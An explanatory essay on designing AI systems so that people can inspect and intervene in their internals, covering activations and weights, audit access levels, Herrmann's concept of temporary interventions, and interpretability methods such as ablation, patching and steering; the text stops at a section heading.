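# Inspecting and Intervening in the Internals of AI Systems as a Design Requirement

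## What can be read and changed inside an AI system

Most current AI systems use neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on large sets of learned numbers. People with the right access can read these numbers while the program runs, change some of them and see how the result changes. With a human colleague, they can only ask questions and observe. One proposal is to design AI systems for this access from the start, so that people can test a system, correct it in a single case and explore how it works.

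*From Attribution to Action* (Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which CLIP, a model that matches images with written labels, gives a photograph of a female doctor the label "nurse". An engineer who wants to know why can try more photographs, for instance of men and women in the same coat and pose. If the label shifts towards "nurse" whenever a woman replaces a man, the engineer has good evidence of a bias but doesn't know what in the model produces it. Alternatively, the engineer can list the internal components that contributed most to the label. These include number 3177, which responds to images of women. The engineer can then change its value from 3.3 to zero for this photograph and run the model again. If the label becomes "doctor", the component was contributing to the mistake, at least in this photograph.

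### Parameters and activations

A neural network consists of processing units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by the weight, or strength, of the connection it came through, adds up the results and passes a number on. Weights are one kind of parameter, a stored value that shapes a system's behaviour. The alarm threshold in a monitoring system is another, though machine-learning texts often use "parameter" only for values that a model learns from data. The number a neuron passes on is called an activation, and it is computed anew for each input.

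A neuron might have two incoming connections, with weights 0.5 and −1. If a photograph produces the inputs 6 and 1, the neuron computes 0.5 × 6 − 1 × 1 = 2. If the next photograph produces 2 and 0, the result is 1. The activations differ even though the weights are the same. (Neurons in real AI systems usually also add a constant and apply one more simple step, such as replacing negative results with zero.) An engineer who overwrites the 2 with zero changes only that computation, while overwriting the weight of 0.5 with zero changes the neuron's response to every later photograph that gives that connection a nonzero input.

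Training sets the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that the network works through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. In an image model, the first layers come to respond to edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers to faces or objects. Developers can later adapt the model by training it further on a smaller set of data, which they call fine-tuning. Running the trained network, called inference, normally does not change the weights. The network takes an input, and each layer computes its activations from the layer before until the last layer produces the output.

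An engineer can have all of these numbers on a disk and still not know how the network works. In November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take a person almost 89,000 years to read at one per second.

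The size of a network is probably a lesser obstacle to understanding it than the way it is organised. *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (OpenAI, 2025) points out that developers design the rules of training but do not write the resulting behaviour, so there is no list of instructions to recover. Each neuron in an ordinary network connects to thousands of others, and most neurons seem to perform many distinct functions. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of attempts to work out what networks compute, calls this superposition, where one neuron encodes several unrelated concepts. If the same neuron responded to snow and to legal vocabulary, a reader could not tell from a high activation which one the network had detected.

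For this reason, Labarta and colleagues obtained component 3177 with a sparse autoencoder rather than using a single neuron. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The component's name, "woman", comes from comparing the images that activate it most strongly with a set of words. This name is an interpretation and could be wrong or too narrow. The review also notes that the field has no accepted measure for telling a faithful explanation from one that people have imposed on the numbers. Switching the component off is one way to test an explanation.

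### Where a person can act

Developers usually combine a model with other software into a system, as ChatGPT combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. A person can therefore act on the system at five places.

- The input data. The engineer can crop the photograph or replace it. The operator of a chatbot can change the standing instructions that the model receives along with each user's message.
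- The thresholds and rules around the model. In an example from Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, software warns that a pump needs replacing when its pressure fluctuates too much, and the plant operator raises the limit. Filters that block certain requests or answers also belong here.
- The activations. Setting component 3177 to zero is a change of this kind. Engineers call it ablation when they remove a component's contribution to see what changes, and steering when they add to activations or rescale them to push behaviour in a chosen direction.
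- The weights, through further training or direct editing.
- The output. A clerk can reject an order that a warehouse system has drawn up, or correct the quantity before the order goes out.

People can often make the same correction at several of these places. Herrmann describes a driver who sees that her self-parking car is about to roll onto the unprotected soil around a tree. She can stand between the car and the tree so that the sensors register an obstacle sooner. She can tell the car to change direction at a greater distance from obstacles during this manoeuvre. Or she can leave the sensing and deciding to the car and press a button each time it should change direction. Herrmann calls these the levels of sensing, deciding and acting, and wants interfaces that let people choose among them because choosing the right level saves effort. The choice also depends on knowing where the fault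 lies, since changing the distance setting is a poor way to correct for a dirty camera.

The driver can use any of her three options without reading the car's software. Much of what Herrmann means by intervening would likewise work on a system whose internals nobody can see. Access to activations and weights also lets people intervene in the steps by which a model arrives at its output, and this kind of intervention requires the most specialised tools.

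### What vanishes and what persists

A change to an activation lasts for only one run, because the network computes new activations from its stored weights for each input. *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* (2026), a study of models that write medical reports from images, cites several methods that edit a network's internal state in this way without changing its weights. A change to a weight stays until someone reverses it. Retraining changes many weights at once, so reversing it in practice means going back to a saved copy of the model.

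How long a change lasts depends only partly on whether it is made to the weights or the activations. Software can repeat the same activation edit on every run, which in effect makes the change permanent for users even though the weights stay the same. Language models also produce text in small pieces and process what they have already written before producing each new piece, so an edit made during one sentence can influence the next through the words already written.

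Thresholds, rules and standing instructions are stored settings, and a new value persists unless the designer has made it expire. Herrmann uses "intervention" only for changes that end after a set time or a single case, and calls a lasting change to the system a "reconfiguration". Effects outside the system can last longer than either kind of change. For example, an order that has reached the supplier remains with the supplier after the warehouse software has returned to normal.

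Users can easily mistake a change to a model's activations for a change to its weights. Eight practitioners tried the tool built by Labarta and colleagues, which they used to rescale activations for one image. Four believed they were adjusting weights, and a fifth believed they were fine-tuning the model. People who believe this may assume they have permanently repaired the model, or may avoid making changes for fear of spoiling it for others.

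### Levels of access

The model's owner controls how many of the five places a person can reach. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) borrows terms for levels of access from software testing and adds two of its own, "de facto white-box" and "outside-the-box". The paper uses "audit" to mean a structured evaluation that looks for risks in a system. The table lists the paper's levels and the tests that each one permits. An attack here is an input designed to make the system fail, and a gradient measures how the result would shift if a given number inside the network, or in its input, changed slightly.

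| Access | What the person gets | What the person can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for any chosen input | Run test sets; try attacks written by hand, found by trial and error or developed on another model |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind each word of an answer | Also guide attacks by those probabilities |
| De facto white-box | Any computation on the internals, but no copy of the parameters | Also use gradients, study and alter activations, fine-tune |
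| White-box | The full system | Also copy the parameters |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, documentation, results of internal tests | Check the data and the methods of development |

An evaluator with black-box access cannot study the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot declines a request, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter in front of it. Casper and colleagues list this as one reason black-box evaluators have trouble tracing problems to their source.

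The two ends of the scale have fairly settled meanings. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as one that outsiders can use only as a black box. An open-weight model comes with its complete weights, a full description of its architecture, the tokenizer that splits text into pieces, and enough code to run the model on any input. Anyone who downloads such a model and has the hardware to run it has white-box access, though the training data need not be included.

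Definitions of grey-box access differ. Casper and colleagues use the term for partial views of a network's internals. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which concerns investigations after something has gone wrong, excludes the model's internals from grey-box access and includes server logs, the prompts in force and records of an AI agent's actions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classes the same logs as outside-the-box material. It also places custom fine-tuning outside the box, whereas Casper and colleagues include it in white-box access. An auditor promised "white-box access" might therefore be allowed to read the weights but not to retrain the model. For intervention, white-box access has to mean being able to read and change weights and activations.

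Some proposals make the degree of access depend on the stakes. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) has three levels for outside evaluators, each pairing a degree of model access with a degree of background information. Black-box access with minimal information might suit a minor update, and grey-box access with substantial information might suit a model with a significant jump in capability. The top level combines white-box access with comprehensive information.

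These colours describe a relationship between a person and a system. The same model can be a white box to the company that made it, a grey box to a firm that builds a product on it, and a black box to a regulator who arrives after an accident. The product firm cannot see the weights, but it can still influence the system considerably by changing inputs, rules and outputs. White-box access does not by itself bring understanding, because the weights are unlabelled numbers, 2.8 trillion of them in Kimi K3.1 Pro.

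### Quality assurance, control and design requirements

People inspect or change a system's internals for two purposes, quality assurance and control. Quality assurance means finding and fixing faults before and during use. Control is the ability to change what the system does; Bengio and colleagues define it similarly and include halting the system if it acts in unwanted ways. In the CLIP case, quality assurance involves finding out how often the model demotes women, for which occupations and through which components, and then checking whether a repair creates new errors elsewhere. Control involves making the model label this photograph correctly now.

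Knowledge of a system and control over it can exist separately. A regulator may learn of a fault from a thorough test report but have no means of correcting it. A user with a slider for each component may recover the label "doctor" for one photograph but leave the bias in place for every other. Switching off a component can serve as a test, which has to isolate a cause, or as a correction, which has to produce the right output without doing damage. The correction may work even if the user is wrong about the cause.

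A design requirement is a condition that designers accept before they build a system and that testers can check afterwards. At present, people can look inside a neural network largely as a by-product of how computers work, because the numbers are stored in memory, where a specialist with permission and the right tools can get at them. A requirement would go further. It might specify that any user of the classifier can see which components drove a label, suppress one for a single photograph, compare the labels and return to normal operation. Herrmann calls the general property intervenability and acknowledges that only isolated instances exist so far, such as the party button on a heating system. He also accepts that the benefits of intervening must outweigh the effort.

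The case for making inspection and intervention a design requirement depends on what an intervention is and how it differs from switching a system off or rebuilding it. It also depends on whether changes to a network have the effects people intend, whether they expose faults that ordinary testing misses, and whether people with these controls make better decisions than people without them. The remaining question is who should have the controls. Researchers have used the same family of techniques that can suppress a biased component in CLIP to control when language models refuse requests.

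## What an intervention is, and how it differs from stopping or rebuilding a system

Schmidt and Herrmann (2017), in *Intervention User Interfaces*, define an intervention as something a user does while an automated system is in use that "initiates a diversion from the predefined behavior". They call this way of using a system intervening interaction. The system normally runs without input, either following a plan or reacting to its surroundings, and the user changes its course ad hoc to meet a need that nobody foresaw. For example, a heating system or a self-parking car follows settings that someone chose earlier, and its users step in only when the result does not suit the occasion.

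They also define granularity of control as the number of actions a person has to take to get the effect she wants. Their example is parking. In a car without automation, the driver checks the situation every 100 to 500 milliseconds and corrects the steering, accelerator or brake, which comes to between 60 and 300 checks in a 30-second manoeuvre. She has nothing to intervene in, because she is doing everything herself. With parking assistance, she takes two steps, choosing a space and starting the manoeuvre. In Herrmann's version of the example, she can then intervene by halting the car until a group of children has passed. An autonomous car finds a space and parks after she has got out. Herrmann, Schmidt and Degeling point out in *From Interaction to Intervention* that she now has to intervene even to keep the car out of a particular area.

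Intervening often means returning to finer control for part of a task. Schmidt and Herrmann think it unrealistic to ask people to watch the system all the time instead. Airline pilots have shown how hard it is to monitor an automatic system for hours and then react within moments, and watching is pointless while everything goes as expected. In *Evolution of interaction-free usage in the wake of AI*, Herrmann adds that people will soon have too many automated processes running at once to control any of them closely.

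Schmidt and Herrmann see an advantage for developers too, who need to plan for fewer exceptions if users can handle them. This moves some of the work to users, who must notice in time that something is going wrong. *From Interaction to Intervention* acknowledges this difficulty and calls for timely alarms. However, an alarm can only cover problems that a designer foresaw, and interventions are meant for problems the designer did not foresee.

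### Stopping, working around and reconfiguring

An emergency stop ends the automated process. Restarting it can be slow and expensive, and Herrmann notes that people therefore tend to avoid the stop and let the process run. An intervention leaves the system active in the background so it can take over again. The emergency stop is still the right tool when a person can no longer trust anything the system does, because an intervention ends by handing the task back to the system.

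Herrmann illustrates the difference with the emergency brake assistant in trucks, which brakes automatically when there is a risk of a rear-end collision. When a car joins the motorway close in front of a truck, the assistant may brake even though the driver sees no need. Some drivers switch it off in such places and occasionally forget to switch it back on. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a preset time, after which it switches itself back on and signals that it is on.

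It is unclear how many crashes this forgetting causes. Schmidt and Herrmann write that it regularly leads to accidents on motorways, but they give no figures. Seiniger, Heinl and colleagues (2020), in *Lkw-Notbremsassistenzsysteme*, a report from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, cite a study that includes at least one crash in which the assistant was reportedly off. The rules at that time let drivers switch it off freely but required it to come back on at every engine start, so a driver could forget it for a long day on the road but not for weeks. ETSC (2022), a European road-safety council, writes that lorry drivers apparently switch it off regularly for a different reason, to drive closer to the vehicle in front.

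Ending the switch-off automatically works well when a driver forgets to turn the system back on, but less well against tailgating, because the driver can press the button again. In *From Interaction to Intervention*, Herrmann and colleagues suggest that designers could also make it difficult to repeat the switch-off frequently.

United Nations vehicle rules now contain a limit of this kind. ETSC reports that under the new standards, a driver can switch the assistant off for only 15 minutes. The standards apply to new vehicle types from September 2025 and to all new vehicles from September 2028, according to the German transport ministry (BMDV) page *emergency braking systems*.

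The negotiators had disagreed about what should reactivate the assistant. GlobalAutoRegs (2018) records a German proposal to reactivate it once the truck exceeds 30 km/h, and a counter-proposal from OICA, the vehicle makers' international association, to wait until the truck has driven continuously above 70 km/h for 15 minutes. Another concern was that a truck temporarily fitted with a snow plough may need the assistant off for longer. A time limit suits a motorway junction, but with a plough it makes more sense to keep the assistant off until the plough is removed.

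Seiniger and colleagues would let drivers switch the assistant off only where it is prone to misread its surroundings, and they suggest a speed limit as a possible indicator of such situations. They favor this restriction because they found no false warnings on undisturbed stretches of motorway in their test drives with one of the most advanced systems available.

A workaround bypasses a system without changing it. *From Interaction to Intervention* quotes Steven Alter's definition, under which people work around a system when they deliberately act against rules, instructions or software specifications. A warehouse clerk who wants more umbrellas before a wet week might record umbrellas as removed while they are still on the shelf, so that the software orders more. The order may be sensible, but the stock records are now wrong and nobody who checks them later will know why. With an intervention,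 the clerk would place the same order through a control provided by the designers, and the software could record it.

Whether an act counts as an intervention can depend on the system's design. Herrmann gives the example of a driver who intervenes by standing between her self-parking car and a tree. If the car treats her like any other obstacle, she is tricking it, and she has to stay there until it has finished parking. Herrmann remarks that the car would ideally recognise what she is doing and remember the obstacle after she has left.

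The concept of intervention began as something close to a workaround. In 1992 Herrmann described "intervening use" of ordinary interactive programs, in which a user reaches a foreseen goal by steps the designers did not foresee, or pursues an unforeseen goal "by her/his own methods". The idea did not involve autonomous systems, and the user had only the program's regular functions to work with. By 2017 Schmidt and Herrmann were asking designers to build controls specifically for intervening. They kept the earlier link between intervening and exploring, which means using a program differently to find out what it does.

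A reconfiguration lasts, while an intervention is temporary. Herrmann explains the difference with an office coffee machine that has a knob for adding more coffee powder or water than the preset amount. Turning the knob is an intervention if it affects only one cup and a reconfiguration if the new amount stays, in which case the next person gets coffee they didn't expect. The time limit on an intervention therefore protects other people as well as the user. The turn of a knob doesn't show which change the user wants, so Herrmann would have the machine offer a choice between this cup and all future cups.

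The 2017 definition contains no such limit, but Schmidt and Herrmann add separately that the automated routine must eventually resume, either after some time or when the user says so. In his later taxonomy, Herrmann makes this limit the one property that all interventions share. In *Intervention and EUD*, Herrmann, Lentzsch and Degeling divide the limit into a resumption condition, which determines when the system returns to normal, and a scope, which determines what the intervention affects. They describe an elderly person's home with a fall detector in the floor. When the grandchildren visit and roll about on the carpet, someone turns the detector off to avoid false alarms. If nobody turns it back on, a real fall may go unnoticed. A timer might run out while the children are still playing, so it is better to resume monitoring once the person is alone again.

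### Six levels of effort

Some interventions take a moment and others need careful planning. Herrmann sorts them into six levels of mental effort. The 2017 concept covered real-time processes, such as driving, and he extends it to systems that decide one case at a time, such as warehouse software. The examples in the table are his.

| Level | What the person does | Example from continuous control | Example from case-by-case decisions |
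|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pauses the process or rejects a decision for now | Halt the parking manoeuvre until children have passed | Hold back one order until a storm is over |
| 2 | Takes over in detail, or alters the decision in hand | Drive by hand until the car has passed a construction site | Correct the quantity or timing of one order |
| 3 | Changes data, thresholds or rules for the present run or case | Reduce the speed through a scenic landscape | Enter a rule that certain goods no longer get priority |
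| 4 | Changes a parameter or rule to see what happens | Raise a threshold to see whether this rightly prevents an alarm about a heating system's water level | Have a route planner avoid one road to see whether transport is faster at rush hour |
| 5 | Makes a change whose effects lie in the future | Reduce the garden watering for some days | Delay certain types of order until a supplier has updated its warranties |
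| 6 | Influences several linked processes or cases, with an eye to side effects | Put off several energy-hungry processes in a smart home until the sun is back | Put an order on hold until a court has ruled, although other deliveries depend on it |

The order of the levels comes from action regulation theory in psychology, which divides an action into setting goals, orientation, planning, monitoring and processing feedback. Herrmann assumes that a person has already set her goal when she intervenes, so the levels differ in how much she has to plan and how much she may have to change the plan in response to feedback. At level 1 she only needs to decide when the system should resume. At level 2 she can rely on habit when driving by hand. At level 3 she has to predict the effect of changing a threshold, and at level 4 she is unsure of the effect of her change and has to watch for it. At level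 5 the feedback comes late, and at level 6 a change to one process may disturb another.

Herrmann derived the levels by analysis and did not test them in experiments. He explains that experiments would be difficult because interventions respond to rare problems that researchers cannot anticipate or reproduce at will.

The order of the levels is plausible as a ranking of planning, but less so as a ranking of effort in general. Driving by hand past a construction site probably takes more concentration than reducing the speed on a scenic road, although Herrmann puts it at a lower level. The levels also combine several scales, since levels 1 to 3 concern what a person changes, level 4 her purpose, level 5 the timing and level 6 the number of processes. A plant manager who raises the alarm thresholds of three linked pumps from next Monday, as a trial, would be at levels 3, 4, 5 and 6 at once.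 Herrmann's own examples overlap. He lists entering data about an emergency under level 2 but includes changing data in his description of level 3. The taxonomy probably works better as a checklist of what designers should make possible than as a measure of effort.

### Exploring what a system would do

At level 4 people intervene to learn something about the system or the thing it controls. Herrmann's main example is again the plant operator who receives a warning about a pump. She gets a spare pump ready, ignores the warning and waits to see whether the old pump keeps working. Replacing it at once would be safer, but then she would not find out whether the warning was right. Ignoring a warning is normally a simple rejection at level 1, but here it takes more effort because she has to observe what follows and draw conclusions about the software.

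She will not learn much from one pump, because it will usually survive whether three warnings in ten are correct or only one in a hundred. Herrmann suggests a more informative method, in which the operator looks up old cases where the software correctly predicted a failure and checks whether it would still have done so with a higher threshold.

The following numbers are invented. The software raises an alarm when the pressure fluctuates by more than 5%. In the past year it raised 40 alarms, and inspections found a real defect behind 12 of them. When the operator replays the recorded pressures with a threshold of 7%, the software raises 18 alarms, 11 of them caused by a real defect.

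| | Threshold 5% | Threshold 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 40 | 18 |
| Real defects among them | 12 | 11 |
| False alarms | 28 | 7 |
| Precision (real defects ÷ alarms) | 12 ÷ 40 = 30% | 11 ÷ 18 ≈ 61% |
| Defects missed, out of the 12 | 0 | 1 (about 8%) |

The higher threshold doubles precision, the share of alarms that are correct, by avoiding 21 false alarms, but it also makes the software miss one defect that it used to catch. The change is worthwhile only if a missed defect does less harm than 21 needless inspections. That may be true of a pump with a spare beside it, but is unlikely to be true of one that cools a chemical reactor. If the operator had replayed only the correct alarms, as Herrmann describes, she would have discovered the missed defect but not the avoided false alarms.

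The replay cannot show whether some defects developed while the pressure fluctuated by less than 5%, because neither threshold would have caught them. It also cannot show whether the missed defect would have grown until the fluctuation passed 7%, because the crew repaired the pump after the original alarm. If it had, the new threshold would have produced a late alarm instead of none.

The operator has not yet changed the running plant, so by Schmidt and Herrmann's definition the replay only prepares an intervention. She now sets the threshold to 7% for 14 days, after which it returns to 5% automatically. At last year's rate, she can expect about 1.5 alarms in 14 days at the old threshold and 0.7 at the new one. That is far too few to check a precision of 61%, so her evidence for the new threshold comes almost entirely from the replay. The trial can still reveal practical problems, such as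 the night shift relying on the earlier warnings.

The expiry limits the damage if the new threshold is a mistake. If the threshold causes one missed defect a year, she can expect about 0.04 missed defects in 14 days, whereas a forgotten setting would keep causing one every year. She will also learn more if the software keeps calculating the old alarm in the background and lists every fluctuation between 5% and 7%, so she can inspect those pumps herself. Herrmann's requirement that the system stay active during an intervention makes this possible.

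A replay works only if the records contain the answer. A warehouse has no record of how long its trucks would have taken on a road they did not use, so Herrmann's route planner has to send a truck down that road to find out. But exploring on a live system can affect other people. *Intervention and EUD* mentions a resident who closes all the blinds in the house to keep the heat out while others need the daylight. The paper therefore calls for effects that are visible at once and easy to undo, and Schmidt and Herrmann recommend simulations or previews where possible.

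### When repeated interventions justify a lasting change

Intervening is enough for a driver who occasionally parks beside an unprotected tree. If the space is outside her home and she uses it every day, Herrmann would have her change the setting permanently. He would also reconsider the coffee machine's preset if almost everyone added water. Herrmann and colleagues give the example of a heating system with a "party button" that keeps the house warm for one night. A household that presses the button several times a week all year needs a different heating schedule.

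Noticing such a pattern requires a record of interventions and preferably of the reasons for them. According to Herrmann, the system can then propose a change, or users can make small adjustments themselves or pass a proposal to the technical staff responsible. If truck drivers suspended the brake assistant at every motorway access, for example, the system could use location data to suspend itself there and give a clear warning in the cab. Suspension would then be the default at those junctions, and a driver who wanted the assistant would have to intervene to turn it on.

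None of these works specifies how many interventions justify a reconfiguration, and a count alone would not be enough to decide. If ETSC is right about tailgating, drivers who often switch off the assistant are in conflict with it, but permanently reconfiguring it to suit them would make the roads more dangerous. Herrmann also considers a system that wrongly suspects almost everyone with dual citizenship of benefit fraud. Clerks who keep overturning its decisions have found a real fault, and correcting individual cases does not help people whose cases nobody reviews.

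Someone therefore has to judge whether the interventions were right before making their effect permanent. Herrmann leaves this decision to people even when the system proposes the change. A time limit also gives them an occasion to decide. If the plant operator renews her 14-day threshold five times in a row, she has in effect adopted a new default without anyone approving it.

### Borderline cases

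Schmidt and Herrmann wrote about cars, lamps and factories, and some of what people do with AI models fits their definition less neatly.

Herrmann places short commands such as "slow down" and "consider the availability of staff" at level 2. These commands make sense as interventions when a process is already under way. An ordinary chatbot produces nothing until someone writes to it, so there is no predefined course to divert, and adding a sentence to a prompt is normal use even if it changes the answer. The same sentence would be an intervention if the user sent it to an AI agent that had been working alone for an hour.

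The user has less control over how long the sentence has an effect. In a conversation, an instruction meant for one paragraph may influence later ones. If the software saves the instruction for future conversations, the user has reconfigured the software, perhaps without knowing it.

Rejecting an output is level 1 in Herrmann's taxonomy. It changes the larger process around the AI model but not the model's behavior. For example, a clerk intervenes in the ordering process by stopping an order that warehouse software would normally send straight to the supplier. Rejecting an order is not an intervention if the clerk has to approve every order, because the decision is then a routine part of the process.

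A rejection can also have lasting effects. *From Interaction to Intervention* counts hiding a disliked advertisement on Facebook as an intervention. The advertisement stays hidden, and Facebook can use the feedback to adapt its algorithms, so a user who wanted only to remove one advertisement may have helped change what the system selects later. Herrmann allows for similar retraining on recorded interventions but suggests that a human expert might have to approve the result before it takes effect.

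A steering setting that stays on for months is easier to classify, because *From Interaction to Intervention* rules out permanent interventions. It treats such a change as a reconfiguration, which the people concerned have to negotiate. Suppose engineers find their company's language model too ready to agree with users and counter this by rescaling one feature on every run. If the edit is still in place eight months later, they have reconfigured the system by this standard, even though they changed only activations and could remove the edit within a minute.

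The engineers could try to avoid this conclusion by setting the edit to expire in a year, since Herrmann and his co-authors set no maximum length. The coffee machine example suggests a better test, based on what other users consider normal. Customers who arrived in the third month have never used the model without the edit, so they would experience its removal as the change. The engineers should therefore test the edited model as thoroughly as a retrained one.

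## How a neural network is changed while it runs

To change an activation, an engineer has to reach it after one layer has computed it and before the next layer uses it. This is fairly easy because the network runs as an ordinary program, so she can attach her own function, called a hook, between the two layers. *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*, a page in the manual for PyTorch, a free library for building and running neural networks, describes a hook that runs as soon as part of the network has computed its output and can modify that output before the program continues.

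*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model with 8 billion parameters.

1. She picks three neurons in layer 16 and attaches her function there.
2. She enters the words "The truth is the". The program splits them into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the earlier layers process them as usual.
3. When the program reaches layer 16, it passes the current activations to her function, which can save a copy for her to read.
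4. The function overwrites the activations of the three neurons at the last token with the value 10.
5. The remaining layers carry on from the altered numbers, and the model continues the sentence with a word like "lie" instead of "truth".
6. She removes the function.

The weights are the same after step 6 as before step 1. But a PyTorch hook stays attached until someone removes it, so an engineer who forgets the last step alters every later run. NNsight, a programming tool that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built, limits each edit to a single run by default.

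### Ablation, patching, steering and rescaling

At each layer, the network computes a list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state, h. Many interventions change h along a direction d, a list with as many numbers as h that represents a concept. If d is a vector of length 1, the amount of the concept in the state is a = h · d, calculated by multiplying the matching numbers in h and d and adding the results. An engineer can then change a without changing the rest of the state.

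| Operation | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | h becomes h − ad, so a becomes 0 | Does the output depend on this component? |
| Activation patching | a becomes a′, its value for another input, so h becomes h + (a′ − a)d | Does this component carry the difference between the two inputs? |
| Steering | h becomes h + αd | Does a push in this direction produce the behaviour? |
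| Rescaling | a becomes a(1 + m), so h becomes h + mad | What happens when there is more or less of something the network has already detected? |

In an invented example, a photograph of a doctor produces the state h = (2, 1), and the direction d = (0.6, 0.8) stands for "woman". The network's last step subtracts the state's second number from its first. The result, 2 − 1 = 1, is the lead of "doctor" over "nurse" as the label. The amount of d in the state is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.

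- Ablation removes both units of d. The state becomes (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), and the lead rises to 1.4.
- Steering with α = 3 gives (2, 1) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.8, 3.4), and the lead falls to 0.4.
- For patching, the engineer takes the value from another photograph, which has 2.4 units of d. She adds the missing 0.4 units and gets (2.24, 1.32), with a lead of 0.92.
- Rescaling with m = 0.5 raises the amount from 2 to 3. The state becomes (2.6, 1.8), with a lead of 0.8.

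Each unit of d changes the lead by 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so the two units in the original state had lowered it by 0.4.

For this photograph, rescaling with m = 1.5 has the same effect as steering with α = 3. The results differ for a photograph whose state contains none of d, such as (0.8, −0.6). Rescaling leaves that state unchanged, because any multiple of zero is zero, whereas steering moves it to (2.6, 1.8) and lowers the lead from 1.4 to 0.8. Rescaling can therefore strengthen or weaken a concept the network has detected in the input, but it cannot introduce one that is absent from the input.

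Researchers can also remove a component by setting a to its average over many inputs instead of to zero. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider this mean ablation slightly more principled, noting that zero has no special meaning for an activation. If the average photograph had 1.5 units of d, mean ablation would give (1.7, 0.6) and a lead of 1.1. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses another variant, clamping, which fixes a feature at a value the researcher chooses, whatever the input.

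In a real network the later layers do much more than subtract, so doubling α may not double the effect. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model towards seven kinds of discussion question, such as questions about causes or alternatives, without mentioning the kind in the prompt. A second model then classified each question by kind. The questions matched the intended kind better as α increased, but became less fluent at high strengths. The best match score exceeded 0.9 out of 1 for four of the seven kinds.

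### What patching isolates

Researchers often patch a whole component, such as the output of one layer, instead of changing the amount of a single direction. Heimersheim and Nanda explain how to find where a language model retrieves the fact that the Colosseum is in Rome. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. She then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites one layer's output with the saved version and checks how far the answer has shifted from "Rome" towards "Paris". She repeats this for every layer to see which ones carry the information about the landmark.

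Patching finds only components that treat the two inputs differently. If the researcher instead takes the saved activations from "Il Colosseo è dentro", only the language changes, so she finds where the model represents the language of the prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda also compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". This pair can reveal components that distinguish the two politicians, but not those that handle questions about political leaders in general, which do the same thing in both runs.

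Ablation has no such control, because ablating a whole component removes all the information in its state at once. If the model then fails, it is unclear whether the component held the landmark, the language or only the fact that the text was an English sentence.

### Why an intervention shows cause

Suppose the engineer collects a thousand photographs and finds that the lead of "doctor" shrinks as the amount of d grows. The direction may be the cause, or the women in her photographs may wear scrubs more often than the men, and a different part of the network may respond to scrubs and lower the lead. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with refusals. Even if certain activations accurately predict when a language model will refuse a request, an earlier layer may encode some other concept that affects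 both the activations and the refusal.

An intervention avoids this problem because the engineer sets the value herself, whatever the photograph shows. In the notation of causal inference, she compares p(y | do(h := h̃)), the probability of output y when she sets the state h to h̃, with the ordinary probability p(y). If only the scrubs affected the output, ablating d would not change the lead.

Neural networks suit such experiments unusually well because an engineer can run the same photograph through the same weights twice and change one value the second time. If she also switches off any random choices, only the edit can cause a difference in the output. A doctor cannot make the same comparison, because she cannot give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same moment. According to Joshi and colleagues, a difference in the network's output shows that intervening at this point changes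 the behaviour under the conditions tested, but not that the engineer has found the only mechanism behind it or that the result will hold for new kinds of input.

Suppressing a component tests whether it is necessary for a behaviour, and amplifying it tests whether it is sufficient. In the CLIP case from Labarta and colleagues, the component "woman" is necessary for the wrong label if setting it to zero changes the label to "doctor". To test sufficiency, the engineer would take a photograph that the model labels "doctor" and strengthen the component to see whether the label becomes "nurse". In the invented example, any α above 5 pushes the lead below zero and changes the label to "nurse". The direction is sufficient for that label, but only at those strengths and in combination with the rest of that photograph.

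Patching can test whether activations are necessary or sufficient for an answer, depending on which run the researcher overwrites. If she copies activations from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run and the answer "Rome" disappears, the activations she replaced were necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising. If she copies activations from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run and "Rome" appears, the copied activations were sufficient. This is called denoising.

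The two tests can give different results for the same component. Suppose a model completes a phrase correctly only if components A and B both work. Noising either one breaks the behaviour, so both look important. Denoising either one alone restores nothing, because the other still carries the wrong information. If A or B alone is enough, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising either one doesn't break it, so a researcher who relies on noising will conclude that neither matters.

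Real models contain such redundancy. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which researchers ablated a component that normally supplies a name in a sentence, and other components took over. They also cite work in which the backup made up about 70% of the loss, so the ablation revealed only about 30% of the original component's contribution. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports three features in small language models that could substitute for one another. Suppressing one left the model's answers to unrelated tasks intact, but suppressing all three at the same strength reduced those answers to placeholder text. Testing components one at a time can therefore miss what they do together.

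### Finding something to change

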